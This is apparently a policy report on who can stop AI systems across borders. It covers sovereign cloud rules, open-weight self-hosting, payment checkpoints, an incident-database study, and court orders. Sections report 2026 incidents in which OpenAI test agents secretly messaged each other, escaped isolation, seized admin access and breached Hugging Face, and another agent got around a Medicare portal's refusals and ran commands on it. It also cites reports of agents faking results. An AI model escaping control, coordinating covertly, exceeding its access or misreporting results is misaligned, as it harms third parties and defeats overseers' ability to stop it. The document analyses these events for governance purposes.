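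It is unclear whether a level 4 service could use an American model. The criteria for software refer to an EU definition based on computer code, and model weights are not obviously code. If the weights count as software, the provider would have to show that no foreign company effectively controls the model's development. A European firm that maintained its own version of an open-weight model might be able to show this.

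The exception at level 3 could readmit US companies. Under Article 18, the Commission could approve a foreign country, making its companies eligible for an audit at that level. Among other things, the country would need an open market for European cloud services and an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately. It must also have no measures in place to make a provider disrupt its service or apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.

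*Cloud* cites a report that this still allows American companies to win approval, but on a plain reading that would be difficult. Export-control and sanctions laws already give the US government these powers, whether or not it uses them. An executive promise to use them sparingly would probably not be enough. The United States has given the United Arab Emirates such a promise about chips. Officials called it "ironclad", but Chavez notes that it has no basis in law. If Congress wrote limits on cutoffs into law, the Commission would have better grounds for approval.

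Chavez argues that if American services still could not qualify after binding American promises, the levels would amount to industrial policy. They already partly do, since the proposal lists the competitiveness of Europe's cloud and AI industry as its first objective and resilience as a separate one. A public buyer should therefore ask how a given level helps keep a service running, and not assume that every preference for a European company is meant to do so.

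### Open-weight models at home

An open-weight model removes more of the developer's control than a sovereign cloud does. If the lender downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer cannot cut off access by revoking a key or withdrawing a service. The US government could order an American developer to stop publishing the model, but the lender's copy would keep running.

The lender would then have to replace the developer's controls with its own monitoring and filters. It would also have to know where every copy is, including backups and test versions, or it might stop one and leave another running.

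In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) warns that a country that uses open technology without the skills to modify or audit it may remain passively dependent on others. He is also sceptical of local clouds that rely on foreign providers and of "national" AI built on models that outsiders control. In his view, a country has real choice if it can switch providers, set conditions and adapt the technology. The lender's engineers, for example, might be able to start an open-weight model but not to tell why it had begun rejecting applicants from one district.

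Self-hosting also makes AI harder for regulators to stop. Italy's data-protection authority got ChatGPT blocked in Italy with one order. If 500 Italian companies each ran their own copy of an open-weight model, the authority would have to find and reach all 500, perhaps through a general ban that it would then have to enforce. The developer could publish a corrected version or take down the download page, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. An Italian ban would also leave copies in other countries running.

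Each foreign party that Germany removes from the system is one fewer that could stop it in an emergency. Suppose the loan agent escapes the lender's control on a Saturday night and starts paying fraudsters. If the agent uses the American service, the developer might notice and suspend the lender's key, but if the model runs on the lender's own server, somebody at the lender has to notice. And if the lender itself were the problem, the applicants in São Paulo could no longer ask the developer to cut the lender off.

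Germany could require that another domestic party be able to stop the agent in the developer's place. For example, the lender could keep its server with a data centre operator that can switch the server off independently and has staff available at night. A regulator could then order the operator to shut the server down even if the lender refused. This arrangement would protect the lender from an American order without making it the only party able to stop its agent.

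A cheaper option is to use the American service day to day and keep an open-weight model in reserve. If the United States cut off the service, the lender could switch to the reserve model, though its decisions might be slower or less accurate. The lender would need to test that model in advance, because the two models may approve different applicants. The Commission has proposed that governments consider using several cloud providers for similar reasons, but a second American provider would offer little protection if the United States ordered both to cut off service.

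A person should find out why the service stopped before the lender's agent program switches to the reserve model. If the developer cut off the agent because it was paying fraudsters, an automatic switch would let the payments continue. This check could delay legitimate loans by a few hours, which seems reasonable.

### Controlling what the system can do

A country can also leave the model abroad and control whether its outputs take effect. Brazil already does a simple version of this when it orders the payment service to stop paying out. *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (Das, 2026) proposes a more systematic version that would require permission for each important action.

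Das published the proposal as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Das is the only author, and the task force has not adopted the proposal as a standard. The current draft expires on 14 March 2027.

The proposal separates computation from the authority to act on its results. Applied to a loan of 20,000 reais, it might work like this:

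1. The model in Ireland approves the loan, and the agent program in Frankfurt prepares a payment instruction. No money can move yet.
2. A system under Brazil's rules checks the lender's identity, the amount, the purpose and the destination. If everything is in order, it issues an authorisation for that payment only.
3. A checkpoint at the payment service compares the authorisation with the instruction it has actually received.
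4. If they match, the checkpoint marks the authorisation as used and releases the money. If the authorisation is missing, out of date or for a different payment, nothing happens.

Brazil could stop the lender's payments by refusing new authorisations and cancelling unused ones. The lender could not get around this by switching models or moving its servers.

Checking every payment with a distant government office would be slow, and a broken connection would block legitimate loans too. Das therefore proposes doing slow tasks such as verifying identities and distributing the rules in advance, and making the final check locally. The local system would need up-to-date information about cancelled permissions. If it received updates every five minutes, an agent might keep making payments for up to five minutes after Brazil had cancelled its permission.

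Single-use authorisations would also help prevent the duplicate payments that can follow an abrupt shutdown. If the restarted program sent an old instruction again, the checkpoint would reject it because its authorisation had already been used. But the program might instead request a new authorisation for the same loan. To prevent a second payment, the issuing system would have to detect that the borrower had already received the money.

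Das acknowledges that the checkpoint is useless if an action can bypass it. The lender might pay borrowers through another Brazilian payment service or from an account abroad. Brazil could require the same check at every payment company in the country, but could not impose it on a foreign bank that sends money to a borrower's foreign account.

The proposal does even less about unlawful refusals, because they involve no payment for the checkpoint to examine. Brazil could require authorisation before the lender sends a refusal, but the lender could simply not reply. Brazil would instead need the power to inspect the lender's decisions and order it to reconsider them.

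Advice is also hard to control this way. Suppose a Brazilian official asks a foreign model which families should lose a benefit, reads the answer and enters the decision herself. A checkpoint on the benefits database would receive her valid, authorised instruction but not the advice behind it. The ministry could filter the model's answers before she reads them, but that would require assessing whether the advice was sound. It would be simpler for the ministry to ban officials from using the model for these decisions and check their records afterwards.

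A checkpoint also cannot keep a foreign model available. If the United States ordered the developer to withdraw the model, Brazil would still control the payment system, but the system would no longer receive loan approvals from the model. That may be enough for a country that only wants to prevent harmful payments. A country that depends on the loans also needs a lender that can run a different model or have people make the decisions.

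## Who has stopped AI systems in practice

In about four out of five publicly reported cases of AI harm, nobody stopped the system. The figure comes from Perez, who tested his theory against the AI Incident Database, a non-profit group's public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. He used the database as of May 2026, with incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method, had the other 1,400 classified, and then dropped 187 in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

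Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez's data also show whether what was missing was technical or legal in cases where a stop was possible but did not exist. He fixed the questions before either model started, but set the rules for resolving disagreements between the models only after looking at their disagreements in 200 incidents.

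### Who stopped the other fifth

Perez found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. The remaining 241 stopped in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
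| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Companies and other private organisations account for 110 stops, and public authorities for 99. Automatic cutoffs are the rarest kind of stop and the closest to a real kill switch. Most of the court orders (28 of 41) relied on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

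Perez doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. He therefore records no stop for a shopping mall that withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a small child in 2016. Yet he does record one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Another reader might have classified both cases the same way.

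### What was missing

Perez judges that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a usable means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, nobody had such a means, though one was possible. He attributes 506 of these to a legal or institutional gap, meaning that the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to use it or compel its use. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technology.

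The balance changes sharply with the kind of harm and how autonomous the system is. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. This definition includes self-driving cars but not automatic emergency braking.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | | |
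| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy** | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row contains only 35 incidents, so it is weak evidence that the law matters little for autonomous systems because nobody has the technical means to stop them. Of the row's 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents like the loan agent.

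In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. The car could brake but did not detect that it needed to, so the technology it lacked was not necessarily an off-switch. A lender can already end its agent program or revoke a credential, so physical cases like this one are weak evidence of whether it could stop a software agent.

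Agentic systems were nevertheless more likely to be stopped. The share stopped was 18% for non-agentic systems, 23% for those that assist a human decision, and 32% for agentic ones. The difference remains after Perez accounts for the type of harm. He leaves open whether institutions are warier of autonomous systems or whether those systems are more dangerous. Agentic systems may also be easier to find. A robotaxi has a known operator and often a permit that an agency can suspend, as California did with Pony.ai's in 2021, whereas thousands of people may use the same tool to make fake images.

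### How far to trust the figures

The database contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report harm that a company quietly prevented. If there were one unreported incident that someone stopped early for every incident in the study, the true share of stops would be 60%, not 20%. The database doesn't show how many such cases exist, so its 80% figure applies to reported failures, not to AI systems in general.

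Reporting also affects which systems appear in the study, which includes only 120 agentic incidents. Perez identifies just two cases in the whole collection in which a system resisted being stopped or corrected, one of them involving a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer. But companies see much of what their agents do before outsiders can. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research organisation METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

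The two language models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If each had labelled 80% of incidents "no stop" at random, they would have agreed on that label 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is so common, but this value still suggests that many cases were difficult.

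Both models can also give the same wrong classification. Perez checked 24 incidents that they had classified the same way, choosing harder ones, and changed the classification in five. The finding that most systems were never stopped should still hold despite such errors. Resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share of systems never stopped to about 86%.

The judgements about hypothetical stops are weaker evidence. The models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents (kappa 0.32), and there is no agreement figure for whether a gap was legal or technical. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is hard to classify. Perez calls it a legal gap because no institution existed to review and withdraw it. But Wisconsin's supreme court considered a challenge to COMPAS and allowed judges to keep using it with some cautions,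 so one could equally say that a stop was available and the court chose not to use it.

Perez also classifies AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal problem, because the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content reliably would call the problem technical. Informational harms account for 236 of the 506 legal gaps, and reclassifying 191 of the 506 as technical would make technical gaps the majority. His claim that law is the main thing missing therefore depends heavily on how he classifies this content.

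### The Hugging Face intrusion

Perez's data end before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators have reconstructed who knew what at each stage of the incident. OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents, and neither law nor technology prevented it from doing so.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents could still download software packages through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had started in May, during training, to use that service to leave each other messages. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

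On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to one of the tests. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. In Perez's terms, a stop was available but not used.

The agents then overloaded the shared service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it with the known flaws blocked. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the importance of the messages between agents. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

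Agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and used them to start probing the company. Early on 11 July they obtained confidential information from one of its servers. By the next day they had administrator access to several parts of its infrastructure, and they eventually downloaded four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once in the middle of the attack, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They included the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them, but it does not know which one. The surviving agents continued the intrusion and downloaded the private code the following day.

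Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems on 13 July, about two days after the first breach. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's server they were using as a base. It still did not know whose agents they were.

The agents' messages show that some found their stolen keys no longer worked, and one posted a notice telling the rest. Others thought the failure was a temporary fault and waited. The agents had lost access to Hugging Face but were still running at OpenAI.

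### How OpenAI learned of its role

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents in further tests attacked OpenAI's internal systems and set off an alert. Some regained administrator control using material earlier agents had left behind. Agents were still expanding their access nearly five hours after the alert.

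While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to replace them, though Hugging Face had already replaced two after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. This was nine days after the first breach and a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

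OpenAI then quickly stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and closed the places where they exchanged messages. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but six days later it found and shut down one more version. Even though OpenAI held all the weights itself, it took more than a week to account for every copy.

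Hugging Face could cancel its own credentials and close its own servers without anyone's help, but it could not end a program running inside OpenAI. OpenAI could end every agent, but it could not cancel credentials belonging to Hugging Face and its users. Neither company needed a court order to take the steps it could take. OpenAI did not understand its own alerts, and it concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

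Most of this account of OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. METR had wide access to the agents' messages and reasoning, and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the work. But its investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

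### OpenAI's suspensions

After the intrusion, OpenAI did not limit its response to the models involved. It wrote in August that it had paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August.

A second suspension followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident but still suspended training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It resumed this work on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

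Meanwhile, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found new ways to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting. It also reports that the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a more difficult route.

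The September suspension is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop valuable work before anyone outside the company is seriously harmed, but weaker evidence that a developer would withdraw a commercial service. OpenAI suspended training and internal use, so customers could keep using its released models, and OpenAI itself bore the cost of the delay.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported vulnerabilities they had found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The restart may have been justified, but outsiders cannot verify much of the case for it.

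### Who acts first

Perez's published figures show how each system stopped but not who first noticed the problem. An agency that suspends a permit, for example, may have learned of the danger from a victim or a newspaper. Individual cases give a better idea of what prompted each kind of actor:

| Who acted | System | What prompted the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | An intrusion into its own systems |
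| Developer | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Racist and antisemitic posts, within a day |
| Developer | OpenAI's research models, September 2026 | Unauthorised internet access |
| Deployer | A shopping mall's security robots, 2016 | A collision with a child |
| State | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two fatal crashes in which flight-control software played a part |

These prominent cases are not a representative sample, but in most of them the first to act was someone who could see the consequences directly and already had a way to stop them. Hugging Face did not have to identify the agents or prove that anyone was at fault before locking them out, and Microsoft only had to read its chatbot's public posts.

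Developers have the most powerful controls, but they may have trouble recognising a problem in the activity they see. OpenAI was both developer and deployer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no contract or border separated the people who could see the agents' activity from those who could stop it. It still took OpenAI more than a week to connect the agents to the attack. A developer that sees only a customer's requests would probably find it harder to recognise a problem.

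States have usually acted later and on information from others. The US order against Anthropic followed calls from companies, and the governments that blocked Grok responded to images already in circulation. Acting on incomplete information can still be right. The US aviation regulator grounded every 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, when waiting for a full investigation would have risked another crash. Unlike most AI regulators, it had a power designed for the purpose and faced an obvious danger.

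If the loan agent started paying fraudsters, the payment service in Brazil could act before anyone had worked out the cause, as Hugging Face did. Unlawful loan refusals would be more like the COMPAS case, because someone would first have to collect enough of them to show a pattern and then persuade a regulator or court to act.

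## When several countries must act on one system

Brazil can order a local payment service to stop paying out the German lender's loans, but its officials may not go to Frankfurt and switch off the agent program. International law bars a state from enforcing its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927.

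The rule plainly covers officials who cross a border to seize a server. It is less clear whether police break it by sending a command from their own country to a computer in another. In January 2021 police from several countries took control of the servers that ran Emotet, malware that had infected more than a million computers. German police then used those servers to send out a file that disabled the malware, including on machines in countries that had taken no part in the operation. Few governments seem to have minded, probably because nobody wanted to keep the malware. More would probably object if foreign police remotely shut down a bank's loan agent.

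A country usually gets around this limit by giving the order to a company that has assets or business there. If the American developer had a subsidiary in São Paulo, a Brazilian court could order the developer to cancel the lender's key and fine it for refusing. The developer's engineers would cancel the key in the United States, so no Brazilian official would need to leave Brazil.

Even a company without an office in a country may have assets within reach of that country's courts. In 2024 a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's local accounts to cover fines against X, because Elon Musk controlled both companies. The judge also had X blocked in Brazil for more than five weeks, until it named a legal representative there and paid its fines.

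### Three courts and worldwide orders

An order to cancel the lender's key would take effect in every country where the lender uses it. Courts have disagreed about whether they should make orders with worldwide effect, mostly in cases about search results and social media posts.

In *Google v Equustek*, a small Canadian maker of networking equipment accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling copies of its products. Datalink ignored Canadian court orders and kept trading from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its listings to new pages. In 2014 a court in British Columbia ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, although nobody accused Google of wrongdoing. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order in June 2017 by seven votes to two. Most of Datalink's customers were outside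 Canada, so removing the websites only from Canadian results would have let the harm continue.

Google then went to a federal court in California, which held that the order was unenforceable in the United States under a statute that protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish. Google took the ruling back to British Columbia and asked the court there to end the worldwide order. The judge refused in 2018 because American law didn't require Google to list Datalink's websites, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law.

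The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v CNIL* in September 2019. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, had fined Google €100,000 for removing links about individuals from only the European versions of its search engine. The court decided that EU law requires removal throughout the EU, along with measures that at least seriously discourage people there from finding the links through other versions. EU law does not require worldwide removal, but the court left national authorities free to order it after weighing a person's privacy against other people's freedom of information.

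In April 2024, Australia's eSafety Commissioner tried to make X remove footage of a bishop's stabbing in a Sydney church (*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*). X hid the posts from users in Australia, who could still reach them with a VPN. Within a week of the attack, the Federal Court temporarily ordered X to hide them from everyone. In May the judge refused to extend that order. The law required X to take reasonable steps, and he did not think these included deciding what people in other countries could watch. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

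### From search results to running systems

The Canadian reasoning applies fairly well to the loan agent. Like Google, the developer may have done nothing wrong and may be the only party within a court's reach that can stop the harm. It can also carry out the order from one office. American law does not generally require the developer to serve a particular German lender, so cancelling the key would rarely break any law at home.

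The compromise from the other two cases is harder to apply to the loan agent. A search engine can hide a link from people in one country because it can tell roughly where they are. The loan agent's requests come from Frankfurt, so blocking users in Brazil would not affect it. The developer could instead reject requests about applicants with Brazilian addresses, but the lender could remove the addresses before sending the data. A judge who allows only a local remedy might therefore leave the applicants in São Paulo with none.

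A worldwide order against one customer's key is still much narrower than one against the model. Withdrawing the model would interrupt work at hospitals and banks in countries whose governments had no say, so the Australian judge's objection applies more strongly there. The free-speech argument, however, is weak when the system moves money.

An AI agent can also change faster than a court order can. Just as Datalink made new web pages, an agent program can switch to another developer's model, and an order against the first developer would not cover the new model. The temporary Australian order shows that a court can act within days, but final rulings take much longer. Three years passed between the first order against Google and the Canadian Supreme Court's decision. A useful order would have to cover the lender's agent on any model and let the claimant add new suppliers quickly.

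### When one state says stop and another says continue

Suppose the United States puts the German lender on its sanctions list, and the American developer has to cut it off. Germany's financial regulator tells the lender to keep serving its existing borrowers, but the lender can no longer use the developer's model to do so. The developer will obey the United States, because the United States can prosecute its executives and Germany can at most fine its European business.

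In such a conflict, the stop order is easier to carry out, because any one of several parties can halt a system, while keeping it running requires all of them to cooperate. German officials could fine the developer for leaving, but they could not keep the model running.

The EU has a 1996 law for conflicts like this one, known as the Blocking Statute. It forbids EU companies to comply with the American sanctions laws listed in its annex, bars EU courts from giving effect to foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for their losses. A company that would suffer serious damage by defying the United States can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

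The best-known test of the statute began in 2018, when Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, while the maximum German fine for breaching the statute was €500,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that a company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company is obeying a listed American law, it must prove that it had another motive. If it can't, a court must still consider whether forcing it to continue the contract would cause it disproportionate losses.

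The statute would do little for the German lender. The list, as the EU extended it in 2018, covers American measures on Cuba and Iran, but not the sanctions on the International Criminal Court or the June order against Anthropic. Adding a law to the list would bind European companies, including the European subsidiaries of American ones, but the developer, being in the United States, could still withdraw the model.

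Governments have sometimes settled such conflicts by agreement. Chavez describes the US Treasury's collection of data on European payments from SWIFT, the international bank-messaging network. After newspapers disclosed this in 2006, allied governments obtained European oversight of each request. He also points to American agreements with Britain and Australia on cross-border demands for data. No similar agreement covers orders to stop a service, and American export rules even allow officials to revoke a licence without notice.

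The Canadian case offers a more modest safeguard. The Supreme Court allowed Google to ask for changes if the order forced it to break another country's law. A stop order could include the same right, with a deadline of a few hours, so that a developer could tell the judge that a foreign hospital was still using the system.

### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Two governments can issue conflicting orders only if both know what is happening. In 2026, the Australian government went nearly three months without knowing that an American company's agent had broken into one of the government's systems.

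Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some requests and the agent found a way around the refusals.

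The agent had found a way to make the server run commands sent through its public reporting page. It read parts of the portal's internal program files, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's security team began reviewing billions of past agent runs, and by 12 August it had recorded the breach. OpenAI did not tell Australia until four weeks later, on 10 September, when it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments. Agency staff opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They took the portal offline at six that evening.

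The government was also slow to pass on its own warnings. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Setting up a call between Australian officials and OpenAI's security team in San Francisco took another few days. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement. Secrecy may have helped the investigation, but it would also have delayed a warning to other governments with similar portals.

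OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it was better to give partial information early. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

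### What Australia could have stopped

Services Australia had the authority and the technical means to take the portal offline at any time without anyone else's permission, but it did not know about the breach. The portal stayed up for 88 days after the breach, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email.

Australia could not have stopped the agent directly, because it ran on OpenAI's systems. If officials had noticed the attack at five in the morning on 19 June, they could have closed the portal, but the agent might have tried another website, as it had already done once. To end the run, they would have had to reach someone at OpenAI who could identify it among a vast number of others. By September the run had probably ended, but anyone else who found the flaw could still have exploited it.

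Earlier notice would have closed that flaw sooner. OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time and told the state government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The same speed in June would have cut the wait for an email from 83 days to two. This comparison slightly overstates the new system's benefit, because a company watches more carefully after a scandal.

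The Australian government is considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. A reporting duty would help most with companies that discover their own mistakes, as OpenAI did. It would do nothing about a company that never checks for mistakes or a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to attack. Australia would need to detect those incidents itself, and it detected nothing in June.

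### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Countries have more practice stopping the same dangerous machine when it is an aircraft. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia with 189 on board. China and Indonesia grounded the 737 MAX the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU closed their airspace to it on 12 March.

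The aviation regulator of the United States, where Boeing designed and built the aircraft, told other countries on 11 March that the MAX was airworthy, and said the next evening that it saw no basis for grounding it. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data on the flight's path. Canada had stopped MAX flights a few hours earlier on the basis of similar satellite data. By then dozens of countries had done so on less evidence.

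Those countries did not need American consent, because the Chicago Convention of 1944 recognises each state's full sovereignty over its airspace. The same treaty system sets out whom states should inform about a dangerous design and which country leads the investigation of a crash. Countries also chose for themselves when to let the MAX return. The United States did so in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, while Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

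A state can do something similar with AI by telling its own banks and hospitals to stop using a model, without waiting for the developer's government. If many states did this at once, the developer would lose much of its market, and its government would have to explain why it saw no danger.

The comparison fails because an AI agent is harder to identify at a border than an aircraft. An aircraft appears on radar, carries a registration number and needs a runway. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service in 2019, and every regulator could find the ones in its country. The agent that entered the Medicare portal arrived as ordinary internet traffic. Australia could not have blocked OpenAI's agents from its networks without knowing which traffic was theirs, and cutting itself off from the internet would have done far more damage than the agent did.

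Grounding also protected everyone on the aircraft and beneath it, but when Brazil bars the loan agent from its payment system, the agent can still refuse applicants. An airline can fly a different type of aircraft while it waits, at some cost, but a lender without analysts may have no substitute for the agent.

### Who can tell, ask or order whom

None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed fully explains how the parties involved in stopping a system should coordinate. At the start of December 2026, arrangements between governments mostly let one state inform another.

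| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it allows during an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Inform |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Inform; each state acts under its own law |
| International network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including Australia, Britain, the EU and the US | Inform |
| 24-hour contacts under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | About 80 states, but not China | Request help with an investigation or the preservation of data |
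| RAND's work on loss of control | None; it advises governments | Nothing by itself |

The US–China channel for AI incidents matters most politically. The two governments agreed to it during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, along with a wider AI dialogue. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text uses "AI", but in both the governments promise a channel for incidents (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The dialogue falls under the two countries' trade talks, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

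Bessent said in November that the United States and China would be able to warn each other promptly about a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Neither government has publicly explained who would receive a warning or what would happen next (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). If a Chinese company's agent broke into American hospitals' computer systems, the United States could warn Beijing and ask it to stop the agent, but Beijing has not publicly committed to doing so.

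Later US-China talks might produce protocols for responding to uncontrollable agents, which Bessent has mentioned as a possible subject (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The two countries scheduled their next round for 27 November (udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). A binding international power to order a system stopped looks unlikely for now, because Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

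The channel could also disappear. The two countries held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but the dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A channel that both countries' technical agencies staffed and tested every month might last longer than one that depends on two senior politicians.

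The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. States that join must assess whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, set up domestic oversight and share information with one another. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The convention creates no body that could order a company to stop a system, and it does not require one member to stop a system at another's request.

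The network of AI institutes began in November 2024 and mainly compares methods for testing models. Its scientists could help a foreign counterpart work out what an agent was doing. But an institute can share only what it knows, and Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach four days after Services Australia took the portal offline.

The Budapest Convention of 2001 comes closer to what an emergency requires. Each member keeps a contact on duty day and night, and Australia could have asked the American contact to have OpenAI's logs preserved. However, the convention deals with crime and evidence, so it would not usually cover a request to shut down an agent. Formal requests for evidence can also be slow. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer them.

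In a 2025 report, the European branch of RAND, an American research organisation, urged governments to agree in advance how to recognise a loss of control over an AI system, whom to alert and how to contain the emergency. In other work that year, RAND examined last resorts such as shutting down the global internet and found them dangerous and unreliable, which is a good reason to prepare more limited measures first.

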